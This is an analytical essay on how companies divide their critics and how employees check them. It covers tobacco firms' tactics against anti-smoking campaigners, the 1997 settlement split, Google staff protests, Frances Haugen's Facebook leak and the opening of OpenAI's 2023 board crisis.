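Ronald Duchin was a partner in a Washington public-relations firm that gathered information on campaign groups for large companies. In 1991 he told an association of American cattle farmers that there were four kinds of activists and that each needed different treatment. Carter describes the scheme in *Mongoven, Biscoe & Duchin*.

| Kind | What they want | Treatment |
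|---|---|---|
| Radicals | To change the system | Isolate them |
| Opportunists | Power, success or celebrity | Let them share in a partial victory |
| Idealists | To help others, with nothing to gain themselves | Persuade them that their campaign harms somebody, so that they become realists |
| Realists | Gradual change within the system | Draw them into a compromise |

Duchin gave realists the highest priority. He expected that once they reached an agreement with the industry, the radicals would lose credibility and the opportunists would accept the deal. His labels depend partly on what the company offers, since someone who would accept a generous compromise may reject a poor one and so look like a radical.

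His colleague Jack Mongoven had tried something similar for Nestlé, which faced a boycott over its promotion of infant formula in poor countries. Mongoven helped recruit some organisations to Nestlé's side and set up an audit commission that included former boycotters. Carter, relying largely on two books by critics of the public-relations industry, credits this plan with thwarting the boycott.

Philip Morris spent $85,500 on Mongoven's services in 1993, and RJ Reynolds was paying the firm $14,000 a month at the end of 1994. The firm had an interest in exaggerating both the danger from activists and its own power over them. Carter notes that in 1995 Duchin described the campaign group INFACT to RJ Reynolds as a serious threat that he could help to manage. Less than three years later, Mongoven told Philip Morris that the group was no longer the threat it had been. Circumstances may have changed,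 or the firm may have told each client what suited the firm's own interests.

### Project Sunrise

In 1995, Philip Morris began Project Sunrise, a plan to make smoking and the company socially acceptable again. It meant to continue the plan until 2006. One part dealt with anti-smoking campaigners, whose strength the company attributed to their funding, credibility and unity. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Project Sunrise*, the company proposed in a 1996 document to "drive a wedge between various anti groups".

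Joshua Slavitt, who worked on policy issues at Philip Morris, suggested offering to work with "moderate" groups against under-age smoking. He thought the company could advertise the partnership if a group accepted and question the group's motives if it refused. The offer would also cost the company little, since research has found that restricting young people's access to cigarettes does not reduce youth smoking. Another manager told the board that groups portrayed as extreme would have to spend some of their resources defending themselves.

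Philip Morris carried out parts of this plan. Between 1997 and 1999 its consultants researched campaign groups' leaders, funding and priorities, and staff put the results in a searchable database. In 1998 it offered to fund an anti-smoking programme run by 4-H, an American youth organisation. The national office accepted, but many state and local clubs refused after health campaigners objected. Philip Morris staff also approached local offices of the main heart, lung and cancer charities. The charities in Ohio turned them away, but the company recorded that others were willing to talk.

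Other parts made little progress. According to a 1997 memo, the company's consultants did not expect Congress to cut funding for anti-smoking programmes. The files also contain opinion articles, apparently written by the company, that attack campaigners as extremists, but searches of newspapers from 1997 to 2005 found none of them in print.

It is hard to establish whether any of this weakened the campaigners. The share of Americans with a favourable view of Philip Morris rose from 23% in 1999 to 39% in 2000, but the company was trying to improve its image in several ways at once, so the polls cannot show how much dividing its critics contributed. The 4-H offer did set local clubs against their national office. It also put campaigners on their guard, and the company concluded that it should start with local groups next time because critics would find that harder to detect. The last documents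 that mention Sunrise by name date from 2000. By then staff knew that courts could make their papers public, so later efforts may have left fewer traces.

Philip Morris came closest to a working alliance with campaigners over regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2003 it reportedly agreed terms for a bill with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a leading health group, and then publicly called this a partnership, to the group's dismay. That bill failed, but a similar law passed in 2009. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks argue in *Compromise or Capitulation* (2009) that the law favoured Philip Morris as the market leader and wrongly gave the industry non-voting seats on a scientific advisory committee. They also list gains, including graphic warnings and powers to restrict advertising and reduce nicotine. The alliance may have weakened the law, but it also helped to get binding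 regulation passed.

### The 1997 settlement

On 3 April 1997 the chief executives of Philip Morris and RJ Reynolds secretly met state attorneys general and trial lawyers at a hotel in Virginia. They wanted to settle the lawsuits in which states were trying to recover the cost of treating smokers. Shatenstein, in *Smoke in their eyes*, names one other participant, Matthew Myers of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids.

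The negotiators announced a deal that June. Under the terms set out in Weissman's *The Great Tobacco Bailout*, the companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, accept limits on advertising and pay fines if teenage smoking did not fall by set amounts. Wall Street analysts expected the resulting price rise to reduce smoking by 10% to 15%. In return, the deal would end the existing state lawsuits and class actions, cap the companies' future liability, make new suits very difficult and curtail the FDA's authority over tobacco. One analyst called the legal protection "virtual immunity". Because the deal would change federal law, Congress had to approve it.

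Health campaigners split over the deal, and Washington Monthly's *What Were They Smoking* (2001) describes two groups of opponents. Glantz and his allies thought the deal was an industry ploy, distrusted Washington and wanted to drive the companies into bankruptcy. The former surgeon general C. Everett Koop and the former FDA commissioner David Kessler wanted a national law, but a much stronger one. Supporters and opponents formed rival coalitions, and one group picketed Myers's organisation with leaflets accusing him of selling out public health.

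In 1998 a Senate committee chaired by John McCain voted 19–1 for a bill based on the deal. As senators amended it, the cost to the companies rose and their legal protection shrank. The companies withdrew their support, and the bill failed. That November the companies reached a narrower settlement with the states, which did not need Congress's approval.

### Did the split lose a good deal?

In his 2001 book *Smoke in Their Eyes*, Michael Pertschuk, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, accepted that industry lobbying had undermined the McCain bill. But he concluded that the "killing blows" came from the campaigners' own leaders, according to Publishers Weekly. Later events give him some support. Congress did not give the FDA authority over tobacco until 2009. The 1998 settlement restricted some marketing and promised the states more than $206 billion, but let them decide how to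 spend the money. *Maximizing Public Benefit From Opioid Settlement Resources* (Pack, Healton and Galea, 2020) reports that by 2018 only 2.6% of the settlement money and state tobacco taxes had gone towards preventing or reducing harm from tobacco.

Glantz argued that campaigners could win the good parts of the deal in state courts, but the industry needed Congress to grant it immunity. In Multinational Monitor's *What's Good for Tabacco is Bad for Public Health* (1998), he said that states had already begun to do this. Mississippi settled first, for money alone, but its agreement entitled it to any better terms a later state won. When Florida won the removal of tobacco billboards, Mississippi's came down too. Texas and Minnesota then improved on Florida's terms.

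Givel and Glantz (2004), in *The "Global Settlement" with the Tobacco Industry*, compared the 1997 terms with what campaigners had achieved six years later. The campaigners had secured many of the policies in the deal, though not FDA regulation, and several that went beyond it. The comparison is useful evidence, but Glantz was judging a decision he had fought for. Tobacco companies also remained open to lawsuits. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that Philip Morris and other companies had violated racketeering law, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2009. It is uncertain whether the 1997 terms would have prevented that case.

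Pertschuk is right only if a bill strong enough for most campaigners could still have passed. The companies' withdrawal suggests that no such bill may have existed, because they opposed the bill once it stopped protecting them. The critics had also improved the bill. Weissman credits Koop, Kessler and others with making it almost impossible for President Clinton to support the original terms.

But Glantz himself conceded that the split did damage. By the end, senators had removed immunity from the bill and, he said, a majority of the Senate supported it, but he thought health groups still distrusted one another too much to unite behind it strongly enough. Shatenstein blames much of the bitterness on Myers's decision to join the talks without telling his allies, a decision he says Pertschuk's book fails to confront. If he is right, secrecy may have hurt the campaigners more than their disagreement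 about the terms did.

### When one group settles alone

A separate deal can leave critics worse off overall. Suppose two campaign groups want a rule that would be worth 10 to each of them. If they stay united, they have a 50% chance of getting it, so each expects 5. The company offers one group a private concession worth 6. If that group accepts, the chance of the rule falls to 10%. It now expects 7, which is the promised 6 plus a 10% chance of 10. The other group expects only 1, so the combined total for the two groups falls from 10 to 8.

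The first group has gained 2 and the second has lost 4, so the first could not compensate the second even by handing over its entire gain. If the rule would cost the company as much as it is worth to the groups, the company's expected cost also falls from 10 to 8. Offering both groups the same concession would cost it 12, so it does better by dealing with only one. A powerful customer can try the same approach on competing suppliers, and people worried about this when the American government pressured rival AI companies in early 2026.

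The result depends on the concession being private. If the concession were worth 6 to both groups, each would expect 7 and their total would rise to 14. Myers was seeking advertising limits and money for programmes to help people quit, which would have served the aims of all the campaigners. The 1997 deal was not, then, a private concession like the one in the example, although its critics thought it meant giving up too much in return.

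For the total to fall, the separate deal must also greatly reduce the chance of the rule. If the chance fell only to 20%, the total would stay at 10, and if it fell only to 30%, the total would rise to 12. The second group would still lose in both cases.

The chance of success without a deal matters just as much. If the united groups had a 20% chance of winning the rule, their expected total would be 4, and a separate deal that cut the chance to 10% would raise that total to 8. Myers saw the talks as a rare opportunity to win reforms, while Glantz believed that the industry was close to defeat. Two campaigners with the same values could disagree about settling just because they judged the odds differently. The example assumes that the company keeps its promise and that the groups would have stayed united without the offer.

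### Radical flanks

A split may even help a movement. In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines uses the title phrase for the ways a movement's radicals help or harm the reputation and effectiveness of its moderates. Radicals might make the moderates look reasonable by comparison or discredit the whole movement.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. In each experiment, participants first read about a group whose aims and tactics varied between participants, and then all read the same description of a moderate group in the same movement. In the climate experiment, for example, the first group either held peaceful marches or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

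Average support for the moderate climate group was 73.2 points when the other group used radical tactics and 69.3 when it did not. Support also rose slightly in the animal rights experiment. Participants saw the moderates as less radical by contrast and identified with them more, while the radical group lost support. Radical aims, such as ending all fossil fuel use within a year, had no significant effect on support for the moderates.

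Simpson and colleagues point out that participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which probably sharpened the contrast. Their experiments also included no opponent trying to persuade the public that the groups were the same. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two more experiments, one on a dispute over university catering in Britain and one on a campaign against fracking in the United States. Support for the moderates rose in the first. In the second, support for the radicals fell and nothing else changed. There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory. After Just Stop Oil blocked London's M25 motorway for a week in 2022, greater awareness of the group was associated with more support for the moderate Friends of the Earth.

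Extreme protest can still hurt the wider cause. In six experiments described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, a team that included Willer and Feinberg found that extreme protest made people identify less with the movements involved. Simpson and colleagues, however, found no loss of support for climate policies or animal welfare.

These findings apply only loosely to tobacco. The experiments found that radical tactics, rather than radical aims, increased support for a moderate group. Glantz had radical aims but mostly pursued them through research, interviews and emails. The experiments also did not measure the strength of the rules the moderate group obtained. Duchin wanted a similar contrast, with radicals looking unreasonable beside the realists. That contrast helps the movement if the realists use their extra support to demand a stronger rule, but it helps the company if they have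 already accepted a weak one.

### Imposed division and honest disagreement

A company imposes a division on its critics when its money, offers or misinformation split groups that would otherwise have worked together. Other divisions are honest disagreements that would exist without the company's interference. Some tobacco campaigners wanted fewer people to smoke or cigarettes to be less harmful, while others wanted to end the industry as a profit-making business, so they had reason to disagree about negotiating with it. Companies can also exploit disagreements they did not create, and Slavitt wrote in the memo of making existing "philosophical schisms" worse.

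Dated statements from before the company's first approach would help show whether a group had reached its position independently. Payments, jobs or special access that arrived shortly before a change of position would suggest that the company caused it. Internal company papers would be the best evidence, especially if they listed the people to approach and what to offer them. But the tobacco papers became public only after years of litigation, so people in the middle of a dispute usually have to judge by timing and money.

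By these tests, the 1997 split looks mostly like honest disagreement. Glantz told CorpWatch that the industry side had carefully chosen Myers because he wanted a deal, and that Myers had ignored health campaigners' consensus against a deal the previous autumn. Washington Monthly says that the negotiators chose him as an honest broker. Both accounts could be true. But Myers's organisation pledged to take none of the settlement money, and campaigners had long argued about whether to give the industry concessions in return for state laws. A company memo identifying Myers as the person most likely to split the movement would be a reason to reconsider.

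Campaigners' later dispute over vaping is harder to classify. Some believe that switching smokers to less harmful nicotine products saves lives, and Philip Morris International funded the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which promoted that approach. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How a Debate Over Vaping Might Derail the War on Tobacco*, the company halved its annual donation to $40 million in 2020, and the foundation's head, Derek Yach, left the following year. Critics were right that the foundation depended on the company, but its staff may still have been sincere. A company can fund people who already agree with it and bring their side of an honest disagreement more attention.

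## Staff protest at Google and leaked documents at Facebook, 2018 to 2022

In 2021 a Facebook employee copied internal documents and took them to regulators and the press, whereas most of the tobacco companies' documents became public only through lawsuits. In the preceding years, Google's staff had mostly tried to make managers give way by protesting together. Comparing the two companies can help show how effective each method is, although their staff were objecting to very different things.

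### The petition against Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In March 2018 the technology site Gizmodo revealed that Google was working on it, and employees began to sign a petition to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They asked him to cancel the project and, according to Fortune (2018), to adopt and enforce a policy that Google would never "build warfare technology". They also warned that Maven would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent" (Silicon UK, *Google Staff Quit Over Military Drone Project*).

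More than 3,000 employees had signed by April and almost 4,000 by mid-May, when about a dozen were reportedly resigning. *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2021) puts the number of signatures at 5,000. Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees at the time, so even the highest count is about 6% of them. Nine engineers in the cloud division may have had more leverage per person. In June, they refused to build an air gap, a security feature that would have helped Google win sensitive military contracts.

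Google said that its software only flagged images for human review and was not for offensive use. That June it announced that it would not renew the contract, though it did not cancel the work already under way. It also published AI principles, promising not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Pichai added that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. The staff had won less than they asked for, but they had secured a company promise and a change in conduct, the second and fifth levels of effect. No outside body had issued a rule or opened an investigation. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors.

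In October 2018 Google also withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles and that it lacked some of the security certifications the contract required. The missing certifications may also be connected to the protest, because the nine engineers had refused to build a feature meant for this kind of customer.

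Staff were meanwhile opposing Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that Google had kept secret from most of them until journalists revealed it in August 2018. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) quotes a complaint about "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" from two employees who circulated a letter against the project. They thought staff could not be the only safeguard, because staff would have to discover and resist each new project separately. Members of Congress also questioned Google about Dragonfly, and in July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had ended it.

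Staff protest can also remove an outside check. In 2019 Google appointed an external council to advise it on AI ethics. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan record that 2,556 employees, along with supporters elsewhere, called for the removal of one member, the head of a conservative think tank, over her record on gay and transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the whole council within about a week of announcing it. External oversight lost little because the council had no binding powers, but Google did not replace it with a stronger one.

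### The walkout

On 1 November 2018 about 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. The *New York Times* had reported that Google gave Andy Rubin, the creator of Android, a $90 million exit package after investigating an allegation of sexual misconduct, which Rubin denied. Pichai apologised for past failures and said that Google had dismissed 48 people for harassment in two years without exit packages. He also told managers to support those who joined the walkout.

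The organisers' main demands included an end to forced arbitration, which requires employees to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. A week later Google dropped the requirement for individual claims of sexual harassment and assault, and in February 2019 for all disputes with its own employees. This mattered for external oversight because it let courts hear cases that Google could previously have kept private. Belfield notes that the change covered only full-time workers, although contractors had joined the walkout. Google did not agree to the organisers' demand for an employee representative on its board.

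In April 2019 two of the organisers, Claire Stapleton and Meredith Whittaker, told colleagues that Google had punished them. Stapleton said her manager had told her she would be demoted, and Whittaker said she would have to give up her work on AI ethics to keep her job. Google denied retaliating, said that reassignments were routine, and said its investigation of Stapleton's complaint had found no retaliation. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan treat the retaliation as established, but the public evidence consists largely of the two women's accounts and the company's denial. Whether or not Google retaliated, colleagues could draw a lesson from the fact that two of the most visible organisers had left within nine months of the walkout.

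### Timnit Gebru's departure

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 she and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from training text. Google was using such models in its search engine. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for complying and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google could not meet them. In early December, Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately.

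Gebru says that Google fired her. Google maintained that she had resigned, and Jeff Dean, then its head of AI, said that the paper had ignored relevant research and had reached reviewers too late. The two sides largely agree about the sequence of messages but dispute whether an offer to discuss a leaving date counts as a resignation. Google chose to end her employment at once, so "resigned" is a generous description, whatever the merits of the paper.

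More than 2,600 Google employees signed a protest letter, and several members of Congress wrote to the company asking for an explanation. Google reviewed the episode and promised to change how it handled some departures. These effects reached only the first two levels. In February 2021 Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led the team with Gebru, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her correspondence for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

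According to Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, a company that employs its own ethicists controls how they can use their expertise to criticise it. Gebru's case supports them but also shows the limits of that control, because the paper came out in March 2021 and probably drew far more readers than it otherwise would have. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises a proposal by Whittaker and another Google researcher, Alex Hanna, that AI workers should form unions, since their skills are hard to replace. Gebru later founded her own institute and became a leading voice in the ethics camp of AI critics, which has often disagreed with the safety camp.

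### Did the promises depend on bargaining power?

On 4 February 2025, Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance, which had stood for almost seven years. Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) reported that the section headed "AI applications we will not pursue" was gone from the company's principles. In the new text, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law", according to the Jersey Evening Post (2025). Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, explained the change by saying that AI had developed rapidly since 2018 and that democracies should lead its development.

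Many people who study or take part in technology activism would give a different explanation, that staff had lost the power to make Google keep its word. Belfield attributed the victories of 2018 to a shared culture among AI researchers and to a shortage of people with their skills, which meant a company that could not easily replace them would lose a lot by ignoring them. They also seemed willing to leave. In a small British survey he cites, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers generally. Belfield warned that universities were training more specialists and that a larger workforce might be less united. He also noted that few technology workers belonged to unions and many had signed confidentiality agreements.

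Later evidence suggests that protest did become harder. In *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, Abdalla (2025) searched American newspapers for actions by staff at Google and Microsoft and found 153, which peaked in the late 2010s and then declined. Abdalla attributes part of the protesters' declining success to retaliation and to contracts that forbid a company to withdraw under pressure from its workers. The count is less informative, because newspapers may have lost interest in staff protests. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said in an interview for Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) that the company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had weakened staff across the industry.

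But a company's willingness to keep a promise also depends on what the promise costs it. Suppose a military contract would earn Google $50 million, but 100 engineers would quit over it, and each would cost $1 million to replace. Google would lose $50 million overall by accepting, so it keeps its promise. If a weaker job market cuts the cost of replacing each engineer to $300,000, the departures cost only $30 million and Google breaks the promise. It would also break the promise if each engineer still cost $1 million to replace but the contract would earn $150 million. An outsider who sees only the broken promise cannot tell which change caused it.

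By 2025, Google probably had stronger reasons to take military work, and most of its staff probably had less power to stop it. Google's managers had told staff in 2018 that the Maven contract was worth about $9 million. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Google and three other AI developers contracts worth up to $200 million each. Political pressure had also changed, and several competitors were already selling AI to the military. The signing bonuses that Meta reportedly offered suggest that the most sought-after AI researchers had more bargaining power in 2025 than in 2018. However, the thousands of ordinary engineers who sign petitions had lost power. In 2026, Google went ahead with another Pentagon agreement although about a thousand staff opposed it.

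Even when the job market was strong, having scarce skills did not guarantee that employees would win a protest. In February 2019, Microsoft employees demanded that the company drop a $479 million contract to supply headsets to the US Army. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan count 290 signatures in a workforce of more than 130,000, or about 0.2%. Microsoft kept the contract, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company would not withhold technology from elected governments. The job market was much the same as during the Maven protest, but Google's protesters were a far larger share of the staff and opposed a far smaller contract.

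The end of forced arbitration counts against the claim that such promises last only while staff are powerful. In March 2022 a federal law gave people the right to take claims of sexual harassment and assault to court, even if they had signed an arbitration agreement. Google could no longer reverse that part of its promise. The walkout was at most one cause of the law among many, since members of Congress had introduced a similar bill in 2017 and the #MeToo movement had made the issue prominent. Still, the two promises turned out differently partly because lawmakers wrote one of them partly into law. No law required Google to keep its pledge on weapons, so its managers were free to delete it.

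### Frances Haugen's documents

Frances Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 as a product manager on a team that dealt with election misinformation. The company dissolved the team in December 2020. Gordon and Ortutay of the Associated Press reported that she secretly copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research before leaving in May 2021. Many of the documents had been open to most of the company's staff.

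Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit representing Frances Haugen, used the documents she had leaked to file at least eight complaints with the SEC. Hendrix (2021), in *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC*, reports that the complaints accused Facebook of misleading investors about subjects including teenagers' mental health, political division and human trafficking. The SEC does not regulate the safety of social media, so the complaints had to concern what Facebook had told investors.

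The *Wall Street Journal* began publishing articles based on the documents in mid-September 2021, without naming its source. Haugen identified herself on television on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later. She said that Facebook had "repeatedly misled the public about what its own research reveals", according to EPIC's *Senate Committee Hears Testimony of Facebook Whistleblower* (2021). Later that month, other American and European news organisations began publishing articles based on copies with the names of users and junior employees blacked out. Haugen gave evidence to a committee of the British Parliament on 25 October, and to the European Parliament and French legislators in November.

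Fortune (2021) reported that some of the documents also went to the attorneys general of California, Vermont, Tennessee, Massachusetts and Nebraska. These disclosures attracted less attention than the Senate hearing but probably had more effect.

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta that October, said the press had misrepresented its research. The best-known finding was that Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure applied only to girls who already had body image problems, and that on most other issues in the survey, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The correction was fair, but it did not answer the complaint that the company had known about the harm to some girls and had said little about it publicly. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, called the coverage a coordinated effort to paint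 a false picture using selected documents, and denied that Facebook put profit ahead of safety.

Facebook also pointed out that Haugen had worked there for less than two years and had not worked directly on some of the subjects she discussed. This did limited damage to her credibility, because readers could check many of her claims against what the company's own researchers had written.

### Laws already in progress and lawsuits that followed

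In late September 2021, two weeks after the first articles, Facebook paused its plans for a version of Instagram for children under 13. Besides the leak, the company faced pressure from 44 attorneys general, who had urged it in May to abandon the product.

The European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act would probably both have passed without Haugen, since both were proposed before her disclosures. The European Commission proposed its law in December 2020, while she still worked at Facebook, and the proposal already required the largest platforms to assess the risks they posed and to give approved researchers access to data. The British government set out its policy in 2019 and published a draft bill in May 2021. The EU adopted its law in 2022, and Parliament passed the British one in 2023. Haugen may have strengthened support for both laws or influenced their details,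 and the British committee drew on her evidence in its report on the draft bill.

In the United States, the two senators who had led Frances Haugen's hearing introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. The Senate passed it in 2024, but the House did not pass it before that Congress ended. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's lobbyists had told Republicans that Haugen was trying to help Democrats, while telling Democrats that Republicans cared mainly about a dispute over banned posts. This resembles the tobacco companies' plans to divide their opponents, though Congress has failed to pass many technology bills even when companies did not use such tactics.

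The states had more success. In November 2021 a group of attorneys general announced an investigation into Instagram's effects on young people. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, notes that the investigation followed the *Wall Street Journal*'s reports and names the eight states that led it. They include all five that had received Haugen's documents. In 2023, 29 states sued Meta in federal court, alleging that it had deliberately designed features to addict children, hidden the dangers and collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Nine other attorneys general sued in their own states.

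The federal trial began in August 2026. Within about a week Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, about one month of its 2025 revenue, to settle the claims of 47 states. It also agreed to limit children's daily use, stop sending them notifications during school hours, check users' ages more reliably and give parents stronger controls. The settlement belongs to the fourth level of effect, but whether Meta's conduct changes will depend on how well the new measures work and whether the states enforce them. Child safety experts and some former employees had dismissed the protections that Meta added after 2021 as cosmetic.

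Haugen's documents were only part of the evidence against the company. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified at the federal trial that Meta had consistently put profits before safety. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta in a case that relied on the state's own undercover investigation, in which agents posed as children online (CBS News). The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The states could also demand further records from Meta once they had opened an investigation. Haugen may have contributed to the $17 billion settlement mainly by helping the states decide that an investigation was worthwhile and showing them what to ask for.

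### Why the documents lasted longer

Almost five years passed between Haugen's testimony and the settlement. An attorney general who had never met Haugen, or that attorney general's successor, could still use a document she had copied, whether or not she stayed at Facebook, kept colleagues united or held the public's attention. A petition's force comes from what its signers might do next, so it loses most of that force once they leave or stop caring. This is a good reason to expect leaked documents to stay effective for longer than petitions.

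Leaked documents have no effect, however, unless someone with legal power chooses to use them. The SEC received the fullest set, but in the year after Haugen's testimony it announced no penalty against Meta over her complaints. She also gave documents and an interview to the congressional committee investigating the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, but the committee left her information out of its final report. Much of the same material had very different results depending on who received it.

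The states could use the documents because they already had laws against deceiving consumers, and because a federal law restricts the collection of children's data. Google's employees had no comparable law to rely on. Analysing drone footage for the Pentagon was legal, so an attorney general would have had nothing to enforce even with a leaked contract. The federal government was also the customer, so it was unlikely to limit the work. Protecting children, by contrast, appealed to officials in both parties. Facebook might still have faced the larger legal consequences if Google's staff had leaked thousands of pages about Maven and Facebook's staff had signed a petition about Instagram.

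Leaks and protests also depend on each other more than the comparison suggests. Google's employees could organise against Maven and Dragonfly only after people with inside knowledge had told journalists or colleagues about them. Abdalla found that anonymous leaks and passive internal protests, such as petitions, each made up 22% of the actions at Google and Microsoft. Of the 25 protests over AI from 2010 to 2020 that Nedzhvetskaya and Tan collected, ten concerned particular company contracts, which staff cannot oppose until they learn about them.

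### Research at Meta after the leak

After a leak, a company can make the next one less damaging by letting fewer employees see its research or by doing less research. In October 2021, Facebook restricted access to some internal discussion groups about safety, which had been open to most staff, saying it wanted to prevent further leaks. Employees complained that the change would make it harder to work together.

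More serious allegations emerged in September 2025, when four current and former employees gave Congress documents about Meta's virtual reality research. They said the company had tightened its rules for studying sensitive subjects, including children and harassment, soon after Haugen's disclosures. They also said it advised researchers either to involve lawyers, so that legal privilege might keep the results confidential, or to describe their findings more vaguely. Two of them told a Senate subcommittee that Meta had suppressed evidence of harm to children.

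Meta denied this and said the employees had picked examples to fit a false story. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division since 2022. That number is evidence against a general ban on such research, but it doesn't help much in judging whether lawyers removed awkward questions before the studies began or kept unwelcome answers out of the reports. The timing of the rule change suggests that the leak contributed to it, though a company facing investigations by several states would have had reason to involve its lawyers anyway.

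If the employees are right, the documents that helped the states against Meta also made similar documents less likely to exist. A researcher today might report a danger in a privileged memo to a lawyer, or might never get permission to look for it. The researcher could still testify, but would have less proof to show a regulator.

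## The OpenAI board crisis and the exit agreements, November 2023 to May 2024

At Google and Facebook, staff who objected had to persuade their managers or take the matter outside the company. OpenAI's staff could also go to a nonprofit board that oversaw management and could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board did so in November 2023, after complaints from senior staff. Altman returned within five days, after nearly all employees had threatened to leave.

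### A board with no stake in the profits

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and restructured in 2019 to raise money from investors while keeping the nonprofit in charge. The board's duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, benefits all of humanity. When it announced Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) noted that most directors were independent and that the independent directors owned no equity. Those directors could therefore oppose a profitable but dangerous product without losing money.

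In early November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. The independent directors needed one more vote for a majority.

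McCauley later testified that the structure worked only if managers kept the board informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Toner says Altman did not. She said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter (Hetzner, 2024).

### Sutskever's memo

The fourth vote came from Sutskever. In October 2025, he described his part when lawyers questioned him under oath for a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, had brought against the company. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but it was not feasible while most of the board was obviously friendly with Altman. Then several directors left for unrelated reasons. Sutskever took his concerns to the independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots.

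Sutskever sent the three of them a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He thought Altman should be dismissed. He kept the memo from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear, and he sent it as a disappearing email because he worried about leaks. He also wrote a memo criticizing Brockman.

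Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and so did many of the claims. The memo said, for example, that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told Sutskever this after hearing it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. Another section discussed whether the model GPT-4 Turbo had to go through the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. Under questioning, Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through it, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had named people the directors might want to interview, but did not know if anyone had followed this up. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

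The directors had evidence besides the memo. Toner and McCauley had dealt with Altman themselves, and McCauley testified to "repeated crisis events" that she blamed on his behaviour. Murati also testified, and Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her complaint that he told one person one thing and another person the opposite. But Sutskever was often repeating what Murati had told him, so their accounts were not independent.

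Toner and Altman also had a personal conflict. In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its rival Anthropic. She says Altman then lied to other directors to try to get her off the board. But Sutskever testified that he too thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and that he at one point supported removing her. Altman denies being dishonest, and at the 2026 trial he called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*).

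### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the board to do its job. It gave no examples. Brockman lost his place as chairman, and Murati became interim chief executive.

Over the weekend OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, which would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her position was defensible, since a nonprofit that exists to make AI safe could in principle serve that purpose by closing a dangerous company, but it was unlikely to reassure many employees. The directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed it and recalled that the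 other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles.

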